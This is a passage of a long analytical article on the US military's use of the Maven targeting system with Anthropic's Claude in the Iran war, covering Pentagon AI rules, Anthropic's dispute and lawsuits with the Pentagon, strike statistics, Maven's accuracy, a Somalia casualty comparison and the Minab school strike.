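Even if Maven did count, it would be in the less regulated category, semi-autonomous weapons. The definition of that category expressly includes systems that point out possible targets to an operator and rank the selected ones, as long as the operator decides which to attack. Maven would have to meet the rules on testing and controls but would not need senior review. The definition requires an operator to make the selection, but it doesn't require any particular level of care.

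| Requirement in the 2023 directive | Autonomous weapon | Semi-autonomous weapon | Software that is not a weapon system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design that allows human judgment over force | Yes | Yes | No |
| Realistic testing | Yes | Yes | No |
| Understandable controls, explainable technology | Yes | Yes | No |
| Approval by senior officials | Usually | No | No |

The Pentagon's transparency rules cover a drone that searches for its own targets but not the software that fills a commander's target list, even though one wrong entry in that list can send a reliable missile to the wrong building.

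The Pentagon and outside cloud companies do test each new Claude model before approving it for operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. They give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its responses with a baseline and with human answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these evaluations. These behavioural tests can show the Pentagon how often a model goes wrong on similar tasks, but they don't give an officer a way to recognise when it has gone wrong in a particular case.

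### What does bind the people who use Maven

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five principles for its use of AI, which cover more than weapons. AI must be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" comes closest in the rules to Maoz's premise, because it requires that relevant personnel have "an appropriate understanding of the technology", including its data sources and methods. But it doesn't require that the person approving a strike have that understanding.

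It is unclear how much weight the principles still carry. In the January strategy, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, headed the passage on responsible AI "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the strategy implies that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. As summarised by Small Wars Journal (2026), the June memorandum requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It also makes commanders personally accountable for censorship, ideological bias and unauthorised surveillance, but not for mistaken strikes.

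The law of war binds whoever plans or decides on an attack, whatever tools they use. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires them to do everything feasible to verify that a target is not civilian. The United States never ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon's law-of-war manual includes a duty to take feasible precautions. Since its 2023 revision, the manual has also required commanders to presume that a person or object is protected from attack unless the available information indicates a military target.

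This duty concerns the target rather than the software. An officer can fulfil it without knowing how Maven works, by checking the building through other sources, and understanding Maven perfectly is not enough to fulfil it. Feasibility depends on the time and means available, so an officer must do more to check a building that has been on a list since before the war than a truck that is firing at a crew.

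Maven complicates this by raising the number of targets. If software proposes several hundred in a day, the staff may not have time to check each one properly, and a commander could then argue that a fuller check was not feasible. I find that argument unconvincing for targets that could have waited, because the commander chose the pace.

Military doctrine turns the legal duty to verify targets into a procedure. Analysts compile a file on a possible target, and vetting checks whether its intelligence is accurate and current. A separate step, validation, checks whether an attack would be lawful and would serve the commander's aims. The commander, or someone with delegated authority, then decides. American joint doctrine is authoritative, but commanders may depart from it in exceptional circumstances. A commander who skips vetting for that reason must still establish by some other means that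 the target is military.

### What Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over

The lack of a human-in-the-loop rule also helps explain the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic's terms for military customers had always barred two uses of Claude, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, during talks about a new deployment, the Pentagon demanded that the company drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its contracts for AI services.

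Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Hegseth called the company's concerns understandable but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. According to Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*, the Pentagon assured Amodei that it didn't want to use Claude in either way, but the two sides could not agree on wording that would still apply if Hegseth changed his mind.

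American law does not require a person to approve each use of force. Such a requirement would have made Anthropic's clause on weapons nearly redundant. The directive allows autonomous weapons, and the department can waive or rewrite it. "Any lawful use" could therefore include what Anthropic had refused.

But the clause would have made little difference to targeting in Iran, because it covered autonomous warfare and Maven is decision support. Amodei wrote in February that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News that Claude did not draw up target lists, which conflicts with Klare's account. Anthropic could not have checked which account was right, because it cannot see the military's prompts, and its restrictions existed only as written terms.

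Mariarosaria Taddeo, a professor of digital ethics and defence technology at Oxford, objected that international humanitarian law should set such limits, not a chief executive or a defence department. That law already includes the duty to verify, but it has no specific rule on how well a person must understand the software that proposes a target. Relying on existing law would therefore not settle Maoz's question either.

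### The blacklisting and the lawsuits

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Congress created the supply chain risk label to keep adversaries from sabotaging military systems. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, hours before the war began, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The military called Anthropic a security risk but had six months to phase Claude out, so it kept using Claude in the war.

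Under Secretary Emil Michael set out the Pentagon's formal justification in a four-page memo, which relied partly on the model's opacity. He wrote that the department would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors. He also accused Anthropic of wanting a role in approving operational decisions. He later said the company's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits.

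Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had no good basis for believing that the company would sabotage its own model. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down Claude once the military had installed it. The government conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

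In April, however, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the second designation while the case went on. The court wrote in its order, which The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reproduces, that Anthropic's refusal to authorise mass surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare prompted the designation. At a hearing, one judge worried that the model might not work as the government wanted, and another called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

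On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found it reasonable to exclude a supplier that refused these uses. The majority also took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and make an operation fail. This is a real risk for any force that depends on a language model, but Maoz and Amodei worry about a different one, that a model will do harm nobody intended.

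Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

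Without waiting for the outcome, the Pentagon was preparing by September to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The department trusts the new suppliers more, but their language models are also black boxes.

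## How targets in Iran were proposed, checked and approved

Doctrine requires vetting, validation and a commander's decision before a strike, whichever company supplies the language model. How long the process takes and how much of it involves AI depend mainly on how the military found the target.

Staff choose and prepare a deliberate target in advance from stored intelligence. A dynamic target, such as a missile launcher that leaves its shelter, appears during the fighting. On 8 April General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran, more than 4,000 of them dynamic, according to Lokmat Times' *13,000 strikes, 13 US troops killed in war with Iran*. The remaining two thirds or so were presumably deliberate.

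### Targets prepared in advance

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports, citing former military officials, that US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, keeps a target list that the United States has built up over decades and that military lawyers examine. The file on a deliberate target can therefore be older than the software that displays it. Thousands of people gather the intelligence and study the satellite photographs behind such lists, and in most cases a person decided what each building was before the entry was stored in the software.

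Maven, with Claude built in, also proposed hundreds of targets before the war began, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to a Washington Post report that Responsible Statecraft summarises. It is unclear whether these targets were new or the software picked them from the existing list. The difference matters because someone has checked each entry on the list at least once, though perhaps years ago, while no one has yet checked a new target that the software has just proposed.

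Planners then match the targets with aircraft and weapons. The standard cycle for planning a day's deliberate air sorties takes 72 hours, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It is not publicly known whether the Iran campaign kept to this cycle. The Decoder, citing the Guardian, reported that Maven suggests weapons based partly on how many munitions are left and how they performed against similar targets.

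Reviewers recheck the target between 24 and 48 hours before a strike to confirm that it is legitimate. If they notice an anomaly, they commonly send it for analysis with computer vision, which can compare satellite images pixel by pixel and find changes, Albergotti's sources said. The comparison therefore happens only after a person suspects something, and a reviewer with an old description and one recent photograph may see nothing odd. Running the comparison on every target would avoid this problem, but someone would have to sort through false alarms, such as new roofs and parked lorries.

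AI may also have played a part in the legal review. According to The Decoder, The Guardian reported that Palantir's system uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. Air Force Times goes further and says that Claude drafts a legal justification for each strike. Neither report explains how lawyers used the output. A draft saves typing for a lawyer who has already examined the evidence, but a lawyer who reads it first begins the review with an argument for the strike.

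Finally, the commander approves the strike and a crew carries it out. The cruise missile or guided bomb flies to the coordinates in the file, even if those coordinates are wrong.

### Targets found during the fighting

The military relies much more on software for dynamic targets than for fixed ones. Albergotti reports that its AI is currently designed mostly to identify unknown or moving targets, rather than fixed sites that analysts have already identified.

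The process starts with a sensor. In 2024 Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources, according to CSIS, and the number has grown since. When a detector finds a possible target in drone or satellite video, a yellow box appears around it on the screen. An analyst is responsible for checking the label. Three clicks then turn the point on the map into a formal detection, according to Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain*, a critical essay that reconstructs the system from Palantir's demonstrations, conference talks and training material. Truthdig's *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death* reports that the Pentagon's AI chief described this step as "left click, right click, left click" at the Palantir conference in March.

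The detection then moves across a screen laid out like a project-management board, with a column for each stage of the process. The software ranks the available aircraft and weapons by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike, and an officer chooses from them. The package then goes either to another officer for approval or straight to execution, depending on who is using the system, according to *Kill Chain*. If it goes straight to execution, the officer who chose the weapon may be the last person to consider whether to strike.

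The case for speed is stronger for mobile missile launchers than for fixed targets. In the 1991 Gulf War, according to Global Security Review, Iraqi crews fired Scud missiles from mobile launchers and drove away before American forces could hit them. A launcher that has just fired is also easier to identify than a quiet building, because the launch is evidence of what it is.

A vehicle on a road is a harder case. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an attack in the Syrian village of Barisha during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Most American surveillance was focused on al-Baghdadi's compound. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men. The survivor, Barakat, who lost an arm, said they were farm labourers on their way home from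 an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

The detector correctly identified a vehicle. If Barakat's account is true, the mistake was about who was inside. The detector could not determine that, so the commander had to judge it during a raid.

The Pentagon has not said how much time usually passed between detection and strike in Iran, how often analysts corrected a label or how senior the approving officer had to be. Caine said only that rapid command-and-control systems had allowed forces to address dynamic targets immediately. In March, Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) also said it was unclear exactly how Maven was used in Iran.

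### What Claude contributed

Some accounts describe Claude's role as mostly clerical. Albergotti writes that it quickly scanned and summarised relevant documents for Maven. *Kill Chain* says that neither Claude nor any other language model detects targets, processes radar, combines sensor data or pairs weapons with targets. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026), an analysis for the defence industry, says that people who saw Claude as the main driver of American targeting appear to be mistaken, though their view has some basis.

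The Washington Post's sources described a larger role for Maven and Claude combined. The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), a partial reprint of the Post's report, cites three people familiar with Maven who said the combined system helped provide targeting and priorities in real time. Their account doesn't show whether Maven or Claude proposed a given target. Responsible Statecraft, The Decoder and Air Force Times all attribute the claim of hundreds of proposed targets to the Post, so they aren't independent evidence for it.

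A language model could have influenced the target list without detecting any objects itself. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, said that such models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections from the image software, according to CSIS. Public accounts do not establish whether Claude did this in Iran. If it did, an officer could have checked each detection against its picture and still not known why the model flagged a group of them as important.

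### Missile interceptions and drone swarms

Maoz also writes that AI coordinated missile interceptions and guided swarms of drones in the war. The part about interceptions is probably true in a broad sense. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) lists Patriot and THAAD, two American missile-defence systems. Such systems use computers to track an incoming missile and calculate where to intercept it, but this doesn't require a model that nobody can interpret.

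The statement about swarms has less support. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Central Command Claims Strikes on 5,000 Targets in Operation Epic Fury* reports that American forces used low-cost one-way attack drones in combat for the first time. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, described them at a Pentagon briefing as an Iranian design that the Americans had rebuilt and fired back. His description, as transcribed in Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026), includes nothing about AI guidance or the coordination between drones that would make them a swarm.

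The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by a US Air Force officer, comes closest to supporting Maoz. It says that Lattice, software made by Anduril, combined sensor data to support "autonomous operations", but doesn't say which ones. Cooper also mentioned technology he could not discuss, which troops were using in war for the first time. Swarms may therefore have flown in secret, and a swarm that chose its own targets would fit Maoz's argument better than Maven does.

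### How many targets, and how fast

The Washington Post and CSIS both report more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS says is ten times what was possible before Maven. CENTCOM counted about 6,000 targets after 13 days, and its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) of 6 April, the 38th day, gives more than 13,000. The average interval between targets is the time divided by the number of targets.

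| Period | Targets struck (rounded) | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 86 seconds |
| Days 2 to 13 | 5,000 | 3.5 minutes |
| Days 14 to 38 | 7,000 | 5.1 minutes |
| All 38 days | 13,000 | 4.2 minutes |

The sources may also have counted different things. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), an Israeli official reported 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets by 11 March, so one target can take several strikes. CENTCOM's total is for targets, but at the April briefing Cooper spoke of hitting targets "more than 13,000 times".

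Reviewers could have had more than 86 seconds to consider each target, because staff had prepared many of the targets long before the war and many people review targets at the same time. Critics sometimes treat 86 seconds as the time a person had for each one, but that would be true only if one person had reviewed all of them, one after another, on the day of the strikes.

The official breakdown supports this. The White House count included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets, according to Klare. Shafaq News' *US hits 13K+ targets Epic Fury operation against Iran* (2026) reports that Caine also listed 450 missile storage sites and 800 drone storage sites. Many of these are fixed sites that analysts can study for years.

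A slower pace doesn't guarantee a more careful review. On 11 March President Trump reportedly said that there was "practically nothing left to target", but American forces later struck over 7,000 more targets. If they had already used up much of the prepared list when he spoke, more of the later targets would have been new and less thoroughly prepared.

### How much review each target received

A more useful measure is reviewer-minutes per target, the total time all reviewers spend checking divided by the number of targets. The figures in this table are invented.

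| Invented case | Reviewers | Time spent reviewing | Targets | Reviewer-minutes per target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List checked over a month | 40 | 30 days of 10 hours | 1,000 | 720 |
| List checked in one day | 20 | 1 day of 10 hours | 1,000 | 12 |
| New targets during the fighting | 20 | 1 day of 10 hours | 100 | 120 |

In the first two cases, a force could strike all 1,000 targets within 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, but each target gets 60 times as much review in the first case as in the second. In the third case, the strikes come much more slowly, but each target gets only a sixth as much review as in the first.

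The Pentagon hasn't said how many people reviewed targets in Iran or for how long, so nobody outside the military can work out how much review time each target got. Exercises give some indication. According to an assessment quoted by CSIS, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in 2023 and 2024 to match the output of the 2003 Iraq war's main targeting cell with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. The stated goal by 2024 was 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, which *Kill Chain* calculates as 72 seconds of one person's time per decision. That was a goal for exercises, and a "decision" may have been something smaller than approving a strike.

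Cutting staff a hundredfold doesn't necessarily reduce human analysis by as much. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, said that before such software people spent 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analysing it. If that was true of the 2,000 people in 2003, their analysis equalled the full-time work of 60 people. Twenty people who never had to gather data could do a third as much. So even on generous assumptions, each target would get less human analysis than before, though the software's own analysis might make up the difference. This estimate is rough, because Cukor was not speaking about that cell in particular, but it counts against CSIS's statement that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour.

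More review time also helps little if every reviewer relies on the same record. In 1999, during the Kosovo war and long before Maven, the CIA tried to locate a Yugoslav supply agency from a street address and three outdated maps. American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy, 440 metres from the intended building, and killed three journalists. The State Department knew that the embassy had moved, but the military's database did not have the new location. Jon Lindsay, a former Navy intelligence officer whose research *Kill Chain* recounts, found that each review had relied on the one before, which "created the illusion of multiple validations".

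Some evidence suggests that slower review prevents mistakes. In a study of urgent targeting in the 2003 Iraq war, Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe compared shifts under American and British officers in the same operations centre. The British officers reconsidered the risks before they approved a strike, and their shifts had no friendly-fire incidents and no significant collateral damage, according to *Kill Chain*. But the British also worked under stricter rules of engagement, which alone could explain the result.

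### The official account

The Pentagon says people kept control throughout. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", Cooper said in a video on 11 March, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026). He repeated the point at the briefing on 16 April, saying that humans were "always in the loop".

Other commanders distinguish between AI that supports the chain of steps leading to a strike and AI that controls it, as Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* reports. The Army's targeting manual likewise makes commanders the final authority on targeting and on how much risk to accept, according to Global Security Review.

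Cooper's claim is probably literally true. Even the Washington Post's sources, who described the largest role for the software, said it proposed and ranked targets rather than attacking them. But the same is true of any decision-support system, even if people barely check its proposals. The rate at which reviewers reject proposals would be more informative, because a reviewer who rejects one in five is clearly doing some checking. A low rate would be harder to interpret, since it could mean either good proposals or careless reviewers. The Pentagon has not published a rejection rate.

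In the same video Cooper said that AI could cut processes that took hours or days to seconds, but he didn't say which processes. The speedup would be harmless for copying data between screens, but worrying for checking whether a building still had soldiers in it.

Some of the gains in speed were unrelated to approving strikes. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads the Air Force's special operations command, said AI had cut the time to get intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to The Washington Institute. This made American crews safer from Iranian threats.

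Defenders of the system also have doubts about the reviewers. Matthew Fecteau, the Army officer who argues in Global Security Review that human judgment remained central, warns that people may increasingly confirm the model's logic instead of challenging it. Jack Shanahan, an early head of Project Maven, told Albergotti that the military risked relying too much on machines and cutting human review short. Both men accept that a person approves each strike but worry about the quality of that approval, a concern close to Maoz's.

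### How accurate the targeting has been

A strike can hit exactly where its planners intended and still be a mistake. In 2003 Marc Garlasco, then head of the Pentagon's high-value targeting, recommended fifty strikes on Iraqi leaders. According to *Kill Chain*, the bombs were precise, but none of the fifty strikes killed its intended target because the intelligence was imprecise. The accuracy of a bomb, of an image label and of the intelligence in a file must therefore be assessed separately, and most of the public accuracy figures for Maven are for image labels.

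The best-known accuracy figures are the Pentagon's from 2024, about 60% for Maven and 84% for human analysts. The news site The Slop repeats them in an article on the Iran war, crediting Forbes and presenting them as overall accuracy. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a newer comparison. CSIS says Maven has improved dramatically since the 2024 exercises but gives no error rate.

A single accuracy figure is also of little use unless its source explains what it measures. Suppose that a set of images shows 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military (these figures are invented too). A detector finds 60 of the 100 and wrongly marks 99, or 1%, of the 9,900 civilian vehicles. It has found 60% of the military vehicles and classified 98.6% of all the vehicles correctly, but only 38% of the 159 vehicles it marked are military. A source could honestly report any of these three percentages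 as the detector's accuracy. The last matters most to the civilians, because the other 62% of the marked vehicles are errors that the analyst has to catch.

Early versions of Maven were much less accurate in unfamiliar places. The first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10%, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of Shabibi's article, repeats these figures. They describe software from about eight years before the Iran war, so they are a poor guide to the current detectors. But they show that a detector can lose much of its accuracy when the landscape changes, so a test in one country may not predict its performance in another.

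None of these figures covers deliberate targets, which were probably the majority in Iran. The accuracy of a deliberate target depends mostly on whether its stored record is correct and current, which detector tests don't measure.

### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi's article, which The Intercept published jointly with the monitoring group Airwars in November 2026, starts by comparing alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after Maven reached an American base there. Manson dates Maven's arrival to December 2017. Airwars has recorded alleged American strikes in the country since 2007, so its records cover both periods.

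| Alleged US strikes in Somalia | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The increase in strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional civilian deaths, and the higher death rate per strike accounts for the other 19. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians.

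The higher rate could be due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in four. The increase in the number of strikes is much too large to be due to chance, but other things changed besides Maven.

In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Brigadier General Donald Bolduc, who led American special operations in Africa at the time, told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof for who could be a target "changed dramatically". The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. Any of these changes could have raised both the number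 of strikes and the harm from each one.

The rule change came nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period includes both strict and loose rules. Comparing only those nine months with the period after December 2017 would separate the effects of the rule change and Maven somewhat better, but it would leave even fewer strikes to count.

Shabibi (2026) notes in the Airwars version of *Maven's dawn* that the number of American strikes in Iraq and Syria assisted by Maven's algorithms is still classified. The same secrecy prevents anyone from sorting the Somali strikes by whether they used AI, which would be a far better test than comparing dates. Shabibi accepts that it is nearly impossible to draw conclusions about AI's role without such information.

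His main conclusion is more cautious than the headline: he finds no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data support that, but they can't show that Maven increased harm either. Maven may even have made each strike safer than it would otherwise have been under the looser rules. Software meant to find more targets faster would tend to increase the number of strikes, but so would the president's recent decision to make strikes easier to approve. Palantir replied that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war, but the statement Bot Mutiny quotes includes no figures.

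The comparison offers little direct evidence about Iran. Maven in 2017 was an early set of image detectors that its makers had first trained on Somali drone footage, and the enemy was an insurgent group rather than a state with missile bases. Repeating the comparison with the current system would also be harder, because US Africa Command stopped publishing its casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments in 2025. It still announces airstrikes, including at least 104 in Somalia in 2026 by the start of December, according to DeCamp (2026), in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*.

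## The strike on the Minab school

On the first morning of the Iran war, at least two missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in south-eastern Iran near the Strait of Hormuz. More than 150 people died, most of them children, making it the deadliest reported strike of the war. American intelligence had put the building on file years earlier, so the accuracy of Maven's image detectors probably had little to do with the strike.

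The evidence that the missiles were American is strong, although the United States has not formally accepted responsibility and President Trump has at times blamed Iran. Munitions experts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk cruise missile, according to the monitoring group Airwars (2026). No other country in the war is known to have Tomahawks. In May Admiral Cooper told Congress that his staff had looked into 39 reported incidents and that only the one in Minab "correlated with a US strike".

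The causes are less certain. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so nearly everything public about them comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

### The morning of 28 February

The war began on a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Bombs started falling on Tehran at around 9:40, and staff at the Minab school decided to send the children home. They called parents on landline phones, according to AP, which reconstructed the morning from interviews, video and satellite images. State media announced at 10:15 that all schools in the country would close.

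The provincial governor put the strike at about 10:45, but witnesses describe a later time. A surviving teacher remembered the first missile hitting at around 11:16. Abdollah Karyanipak, a father of two pupils, received a call at about 11:10 and reached the school ten minutes later, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*. He was waiting at the front door when the first missile hit, and both of his sons died.

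Accounts also differ on the number of missiles. A spokesman for Iran's education ministry said three struck the school, and Karyanipak heard three or four large explosions. Some of the explosions may have come from the naval base next door, because AP found damage to at least five buildings in the compound.

After the first explosion, staff led a group of children to the prayer room for safety, and a later missile hit it. Nasim Neyestani, who taught second grade, had started calling parents before the principal thought it necessary, according to a Los Angeles Times interview with her mother cited by Airwars. Parents collected 14 of her 22 pupils in time. Neyestani took the other eight to the yard and then, on instructions, to the prayer room. She and all eight children died there, while her classroom remained mostly intact.

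The school was one of more than 30 with the same name. These schools served families close to state institutions, including the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the Iranian force that reports to the supreme leader. Some pupils were children of officers at the base, and others came from local families. The link to the Guard did not make the school a military target.

### How many people died

In early March, Iranian officials said the strike had killed at least 175 people, according to The New York Times (2026), while Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva told Reuters (2026) that 150 students had died. State media settled on 168, a number Iran's footballers later wore on pins when they arrived at the World Cup. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 deaths and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final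 Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

| Who counted | Total dead | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian officials, early March | At least 175 | "Most" |
| Iran's ambassador in Geneva, March | Not given | 150 students |
| Iranian state media, March | 168 | Reports differ |
| Prosecutor of Minab County, April | 156 | 120 students |
| Airwars, updated October | 157 to 168 | 123 to 125 |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | 123 |

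The last three counts are close to one another and more reliable than the early ones. Airwars has the names of all 157 people in its minimum count, including 123 children, none older than 13. The prosecutor's count of 156 came after DNA tests and includes an unborn child. Early counting was hard because rescuers could not at first identify about 40% of the bodies, according to a spokesman for the Iranian parliament's health commission.

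Some reports give a much higher number of children killed. *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, an early CNN report by Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, cites state media reports that at least 168 children and 14 teachers died. The figure of 168 probably included adults, since the prosecutor described it as the earlier figure for everyone who died.

### How a school stayed on the target list

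The school building used to belong to the Guard's naval base. The New York Times found from satellite images that a fence was built between the two between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near the building disappeared, three public entrances opened, the walls were painted blue and pink, and a sports field was marked out on the asphalt. The Washington Post dates the separation to 2015 and found an outdoor play area in Google Earth images from 2017.

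*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that by 2018 a satellite image showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The source is a newsletter openly hostile to the Trump administration, but its account of the causes mostly summarises a Bloomberg investigation published in September. The school was also easy to find without satellite images, because it had a website with dozens of photographs of pupils and appeared in a local business listing.

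Bloomberg first reported on the inquiry in late June. Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Russian newspaper's summary of that report, attributed the strike to several intelligence failures and poor coordination between agencies. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the version in the Los Angeles Times, reports that at least one American analyst noticed the changes at the site and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. A US official gave AP a similar account and said that the people who developed targets did not know the building was a school.

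Analysts reviewed the site several more times without correcting the record. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Kaine (2026) asks why the military kept revalidating the school as a target after the analyst had raised the concern. The Pentagon has not publicly answered. Each reviewer may have checked whether the base was still active, which it apparently was, without asking whether every building in the compound still belonged to it.

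The Decoder, citing The New York Times, says the imagery behind the target was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the play area had already been visible for two years, and a careful reader could have seen a school in it, as the analyst did. The age of the imagery alone therefore doesn't explain the mistake. The label in the record may have mattered more, because a person who expects a naval facility can mistake a painted rectangle for a parade ground.

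One of The Washington Post's sources said that the military had identified the building as a factory. Another said there was an arms depot in the area and didn't know whether the missile had missed it or officials had confused the two buildings. The factory label may have had some basis, since an Iranian news agency quoted by Airwars said the complex included a workshop for furniture and household appliances. But both sources spoke within two weeks of the strike, and later reports agree that the records listed the site as a Guard facility.

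### An ageing database and its delayed replacement

The official target records are in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB). The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, runs the database, which dates from the 1980s. Each location has a reference number and one agency responsible for keeping its record current. For the Minab site, that agency was probably either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff, according to The Washington Post.

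MIDB still relies heavily on manual updates. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it, so new information in them doesn't reach the target record until someone copies it over. The problem predates the Iran war. The Decoder reports that in the mid-2010s, some American target data on Syria was 10 or even 20 years old.

The planned replacement is MARS, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System, which would update records automatically. It is years behind schedule, and in 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, pointed to long-standing deficiencies. MARS might not have saved the school. It would have had to take in data from the tool that held the analyst's note, match the note to the right building, and show the conflict to someone with time to resolve it.

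The DIA's priorities made the neglect worse. According to The New York Times, the agency had concentrated on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea rather than on Iran's navy. When Trump made the navy one of the main targets of the war, planners depended on records that had not been a priority. Officials describe repeated reviews of Minab, but a former senior defence official quoted in RSN's *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* says that analysts may not look at a possible target again until the military considers striking it. On either account, the check just before the strike was the last good chance to find the mistake.

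### Checks that did not stop the strike

The DIA sent Central Command a "target coding" that labelled the school as military. Officers there, who were also responsible for checking what the DIA sent them, used it to produce the coordinates for the missile. When the DIA's data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to compare it with newer satellite images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. In March investigators did not yet know why no one had caught the error, or whether the DIA had better information that it failed to pass on.

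The Decoder describes target vetting as optional under American doctrine. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether that review included formal vetting. Jack Shanahan, the former head of Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs.

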